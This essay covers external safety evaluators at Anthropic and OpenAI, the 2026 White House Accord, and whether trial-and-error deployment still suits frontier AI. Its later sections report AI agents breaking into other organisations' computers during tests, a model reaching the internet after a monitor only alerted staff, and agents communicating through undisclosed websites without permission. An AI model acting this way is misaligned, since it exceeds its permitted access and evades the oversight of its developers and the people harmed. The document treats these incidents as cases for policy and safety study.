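| Evaluator | Main task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Like an employee's, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
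| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Chemical and biological section of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Testing models and trying to make them misbehave | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
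| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and records from that run | Findings, after redaction of confidential details |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and results for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers placed with OpenAI's staff | Mostly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

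These terms are better than those of the pilot review at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what the company had redacted. Apollo can now explain how redactions weaken its conclusions.

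OpenAI's arrangement still falls well short of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

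OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Three safety researchers it had recently fired thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. According to thezvi, the stated reason for firing them involved improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. Even if the firings were justified, they could make the remaining staff nervous about talking to evaluators.

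### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common auditor or testing method.

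The companies set the dates later, on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January. OpenAI counts its four assessments towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

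By early December, METR was working inside Anthropic and had published its findings on the company's speed of development. The new OpenAI assessments had barely begun, and Apollo's four months would probably last into March. The clearest change to a developer's practice was still OpenAI's repair of its monitoring after the summer pilot, though that repair was unverified.

### Can a developer consult people and carry on regardless?

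Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, classed consultation as a form of tokenism in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), because people in power can listen and then do what they had already planned. There is some reason to worry about this at OpenAI. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, even though such checks were a large part of the job Amodei had described.

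A weak consultation can still be useful if it leaves a public record. For example, if an evaluator reports that it could not check a claim, readers know not to rely on that claim. It would help more if developers said beforehand which findings would change their plans, and afterwards what they had changed. OpenAI and Transluce plan to examine part of this in a second assessment in early 2027, which should cover how test results affect release decisions.

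### When the company chooses its own examiner

The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

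Anthropic chose Faculty and pays for its work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 100 AI researchers said in a letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs. Anthropic says it pays evaluators directly because the need is urgent. It agrees that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

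METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months without taking money from AI companies, but it still needs their cooperation. To its credit, METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with companies had affected a pilot review. For example, it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

Assigning evaluators to labs at random could help, since they would not need to please a lab to get their next job, but it would require a much larger pool of qualified people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

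### Secrets that are also evidence

Companies have good reason to keep training methods from rivals and security flaws from attackers. Attackers may also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

But readers may need the same details to judge a risk. If a lab hides how much computing power it used, for instance, readers will have trouble telling why its models improved. METR's right to dispute a redaction publicly partly addresses this, because a public dispute warns readers that something important may be missing. An evaluator could also give the full report to a government body that can keep it confidential, so the company would not be the only one to see the evidence.

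### Would a veto stop useful work?

SPICE and SCoPEx show that opponents can block experiments that pose very little direct danger. Supporters of the research argued that the world lost information it might need for a later decision about geoengineering. The delayed teams had also agreed to outside review. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide over Mexico without seeking official permission. The Mexican government announced plans to ban such experiments only afterwards.

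Developers can be required to answer objections without giving every objector a veto. For example, a developer might have to publish its reasons for overruling an objection to a harmless equipment test, but need consent for a release that nobody can reverse. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no power to block a model, so for now they are more likely to be ignored than to stop useful work. Voluntary review also leaves out any lab that refuses it. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which would at least stop a careless American lab from gaining an advantage by keeping outsiders away.

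## Is learning by trial and error still defensible for powerful AI?

Staged tests, simulations and outside reviews all miss some faults, so developers of a new technology learn partly from their own mistakes. Learning this way is defensible if people can survive each mistake, notice it soon, find its cause and correct it before the next step. AI developers could usually meet those conditions when a faulty chatbot mostly gave bad answers. It is less certain that they still can, now that their agents have broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

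### Wildavsky's case for making mistakes

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks usually makes a society safer. He compared two ways of dealing with danger, anticipation and resilience. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to "predict and prevent potential dangers before damage is done" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*), as when a law keeps a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe. Under resilience, people deal with dangers as they appear and learn how to recover from them.

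Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because nobody can predict most dangers. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, describes his view that when very large numbers of people make small ventures into the unknown, some get hurt, but everyone else can see what happened and adjust. If regulators prevent the ventures, he thought, the hazards stay hidden.

Preventing trials can also cause deaths. The website Contemporary Thinkers gives Wildavsky's example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a government bans it, manufacturers may replace it with something they know much less about. Wildavsky also believed that richer people are healthier because they can afford better food, homes and doctors, so an expensive rule can kill people by making them poorer. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that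 campaigns against regulation, summarises his test for safety rules: "They must save more people than they kill."

Suppose a rule prevents 20 deaths a year and costs $1 billion. If every $20 million of lost income leads to one death, the rule causes 50 deaths and fails the test. But estimates of that income figure vary widely, so the test is hard to apply. A review published by the Cato Institute, another think tank that favours light regulation, also criticised Wildavsky for paying too little attention to better diagnosis and medicines.

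Wildavsky allowed exceptions to trial and error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In his 1988 book, Wildavsky recommended relying on anticipation when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI because some of the errors people fear might be unrecoverable, which favors anticipation, but nobody can predict them well, which favors resilience.

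He also assumes many small, separate trials, but a frontier lab that releases a new model to all its customers is running one very large trial.

### What farmers learned about pesticides

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They had expected worse. Trial and error works badly when one trial exposes millions of people, the damage is irreversible, the harm takes decades to appear, or there are too many hazards to watch. American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals, and persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

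Farmers and regulators nevertheless learned a good deal about pesticides from their mistakes. In the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that orchard sprays were killing their bees. Entomologists checked by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Orchardists quickly followed this advice, since they needed the bees to pollinate their crops.

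Farmers were much slower to correct errors that didn't hurt them at once. Arsenic sprays increased the usable harvest immediately, so farmers kept using them despite warnings about the soil. By the 1920s, some orchard soils contained more than 40 times the natural level of arsenic, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Arsenic also remained on the fruit. Boston's health department began seizing contaminated apples and pears in 1919, but exporters acted only after Britain threatened to ban American produce in the mid-1920s. Fruit sold in the United States improved more slowly.

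Morone and Woodhouse concluded that long delays had slowed this learning but not prevented it. By the 1980s, Americans' expected daily intake of malathion, a common newer pesticide, was less than 1% of the accepted limit. But Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the ecosystem had been more resilient than anyone could reasonably expect, and that some cancers might still appear. The good record they described is also limited to the United States. In India, the leak at Bhopal came from a pesticide plant.

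They therefore didn't recommend trial and error alone. They found five strategies in use, often only partly developed:

- Protect against the worst outcomes, with barriers that limit the damage as well as measures to prevent it.
- Err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain.
- Test for harm deliberately instead of waiting for experience to reveal it.
- Set priorities, because nobody can examine every hazard equally closely.
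- Learn from the errors that still happen.

Genetic engineering came closest to using all five. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later, the US government issued rules that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, then relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. By the time of the book, scientists had done thousands of experiments without any known harm to health. Pesticide users, by contrast, had started with almost no limits.

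Woodhouse later gave more attention to speed. He argued that people need time for problems to appear, money and access to gather evidence, results that those affected can understand, and somewhere to negotiate changes. The people in charge also need a reason to make those changes. If too many trials run at once, each gets less attention.

### Four conditions

These arguments suggest four conditions for relying on trial and error:

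1. Survivable: the people affected, and society as a whole, can recover from each error.
2. Visible: someone notices the error soon after it happens.
3. Traceable: investigators can find what caused it.
4. Correctable: the developers can remove the cause before they take the next step.

The British Comet, an early jet airliner, shows what can happen when just one condition is missing. Its failure was visible immediately, but flights resumed before engineers had traced the cause. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to guard against the causes they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then found the cause by putting a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure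 inside until the metal cracked from fatigue.

Trial and error can also become more dangerous even as developers get better at it. If they halve the chance of failure with each generation of a technology, but its growing power makes each generation's failures four times as harmful as the last's, the expected harm doubles every generation.

| Generation | Chance of failure | Harm if it fails | Expected harm |
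|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 8% | 4 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 4% | 16 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2% | 64 | 1.28 |

Failures become rarer, so the developers' record looks better, yet the expected harm doubles with each generation. If each generation multiplies the chance of failure by r and the harm a failure causes by g, the expected harm falls only when r × g is less than 1.

Averages are less useful when an error might be unrecoverable, because nobody could apply the lesson afterward. If each release has a 1% chance of causing such an error, the chance of at least one over 20 releases is about 18%.

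### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI uses "iterative deployment" to mean releasing successive AI systems and improving safeguards as use reveals problems. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it had once expected a sudden jump to AI with general human-level abilities, which justified great caution even with models that seemed fairly harmless, such as GPT-2. It now expected continuous improvement, so the way to make the next system safe was to "learn from the current system". It also expected gradual releases to give society time to adapt.

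This argument is reasonable if the steps are small. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its worst failure should usually be only slightly worse. Trial and error has also worked for faults that many users can see, such as the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

OpenAI has since accepted that some steps need proof of safety first. In September 2026 it said of recursive self-improvement without any human involvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

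Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. Before a model passed a set level of capability, the company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. At the first level, it would mainly have to show people could still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

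Under this version, developers would still learn step by step, but before taking a large step they would have to argue that it was survivable. The weak point of this approach is measurement. OpenAI wants to set the levels using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a level based mainly on that score.

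### Robinson's resignation

In October 2026, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but he thought this approach had become too dangerous.

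Robinson's main objection was that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an Israeli report on his essay, also cites his view that these failures become more serious as models become more capable. His examples were the July attack on Hugging Face and the model that reached the internet in September. In the second case, the monitoring system should have blocked the model automatically but only alerted staff.

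Robinson also cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano had warned that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. "If this is the situation," Robinson wrote, "then the time for trial and error is over."

He made that conclusion conditional, and his two incidents can't show that the condition is met. They show that OpenAI's repairs were incomplete, but not that its failures are getting worse. Based on the public evidence, the September failure did less harm than the July attack.

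There is stronger evidence that errors have not been visible soon enough. By September, Reuters had found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission earlier in the year. Other agents had taken over a German website that spring. The Business Times reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German site for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Asianet Newsable. Many may be trivial, and a company that searches harder will find more, but it is difficult to give each of so many incidents much attention.

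Robinson asked AI companies to use the safety expertise of other fields. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds them.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models' abilities within what it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as quoted in The Indian Express. Mint reports that OpenAI was also working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

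OpenAI had paused training twice that year, but both pauses were at least partly responses to incidents, so they are also examples of the method Robinson was criticising. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the reply better, because tests revealed the model's faults before customers had it.

Two OpenAI employees disagree about learning by trial and error, as thezvi records. Joshua Achiam agreed with Robinson that AI companies had not adopted enough professional safety engineering. The other, who posts as roon, called iterative deployment a "massive success". He argued that if it is now too dangerous to make models much more capable, developers learned this from iterative deployment. His argument is a fair defence of past releases, whose errors people survived, but it doesn't justify the next release if an error in it might be unrecoverable.

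Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the term. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. But he says the term also gave companies an excuse to release products with flaws they knew about, which "just speeds up shipping". A company could answer him by saying before each release what it expects to learn and why it can't learn that more safely.

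### Could society absorb the failures?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They believe drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology.

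Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences, which would leave time to correct them. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of real-world learning. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use when the doctor hasn't yet recognised the illness.

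Resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense requires preparation. Governments and companies can strengthen computer security, collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. These measures make errors easier to survive and notice, and they would be useful even if AI advanced much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Slow adoption gives less protection than they hoped. They wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, but the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, before any customer had decided whether to trust the models. They could fairly reply that the affected companies survived and that better defenses might have kept the agents out.

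In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they later set out some points of agreement with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. They also accepted that AI with very strong general abilities would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The case for relying on resilience is therefore conditional too.

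### A written safety argument before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

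A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, a lab might claim that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company. It would then have to show that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff or software would stop the run in time. A reviewer can look for a weak point in each claim separately.

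Senior managers would have to approve each run, and any of them could refuse. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, the people in charge of training would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data for another model or grading that model's answers. Otherwise the company might withdraw the faulty model but leave its influence in the next one. With this ability, errors would be easier to trace and correct than under the other positions.

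A safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the main dangers. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI lab that writes and approves its own safety case could make the same mistake, so an outside reviewer should also be able to reject the case.

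### Can AI developers borrow from nuclear power and aviation?

Robinson wanted frontier labs to work like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown. But nuclear and aviation engineers developed many of their methods after accidents, and AI developers can't wait for decades of accidents if one might be unrecoverable.

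Some of these methods didn't require an accident first. American nuclear engineers were putting reactors inside strong containment buildings well before the Three Mile Island accident. Morone and Woodhouse report that people living within 50 miles received an average radiation dose from the accident of less than 1% of what they normally receive from natural sources in a year. Engineers could plan for such an accident because they knew what was inside a reactor and could estimate how much might escape. AI developers have no comparable way to estimate the most harm a new model could do.

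Layers of protection help most when they fail independently. If three barriers each have a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. A 0.1% chance of a single mistake that disables all three raises the total risk to about one in a thousand. AI safeguards may well share causes of failure, for example when a lab uses one model to monitor another with similar training.

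Aviation's statistics are even harder to apply to AI. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft millions of times, so a part's past record is a good guide to how it will perform on its next flight. A lab's main model isn't in use long enough to build up such a record. OpenAI acknowledges that new abilities bring unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

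Organisational practices should transfer better. A lab doesn't need to know a model's exact failure rate to report near misses, have someone independent check a test environment, or let staff stop a run. These practices might have prevented some of the 2026 incidents, several of which involved wrong settings. They can't ensure that a model has the right aims, which is why Robinson also asked for new science. That science requires experiments, so developers will still need some trials, which they can make safer by using weaker models and strong containment. However, the results may not hold for more capable models.

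### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about how large the next error could be and how soon someone would notice it. OpenAI's original argument is fairly strong if errors grow slowly and people notice them quickly. But if a model could cause irreversible harm before anyone noticed a smaller warning sign, Robinson is right that developers need to prove more in advance.

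On the evidence from 2026, trial and error is still defensible for visible, reversible faults in a chatbot that its developer can withdraw. It is hard to defend as the main safeguard for agents that can break into computers, because the labs were slow to notice some of the break-ins and OpenAI's first fixes left gaps.

People could agree on the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. Suppose building a powerful model a year sooner would save 100,000 lives through better medicine but add a small risk of killing all 8 billion people. Someone who compares only expected deaths would accept an added risk of up to 1 in 80,000. Another person might refuse a much smaller risk, because extinction would be permanent or because most of those 8 billion people never agreed to the risk.

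Nobody can measure such a small probability for something that has never happened, so it matters a lot who bears the burden of proof. Wildavsky wanted regulators to show that a restriction would prevent more deaths than it caused. Robinson thinks developers should show that their models are safe before making them much more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but according to InfoCom, they left open what role governments would play in that decision.
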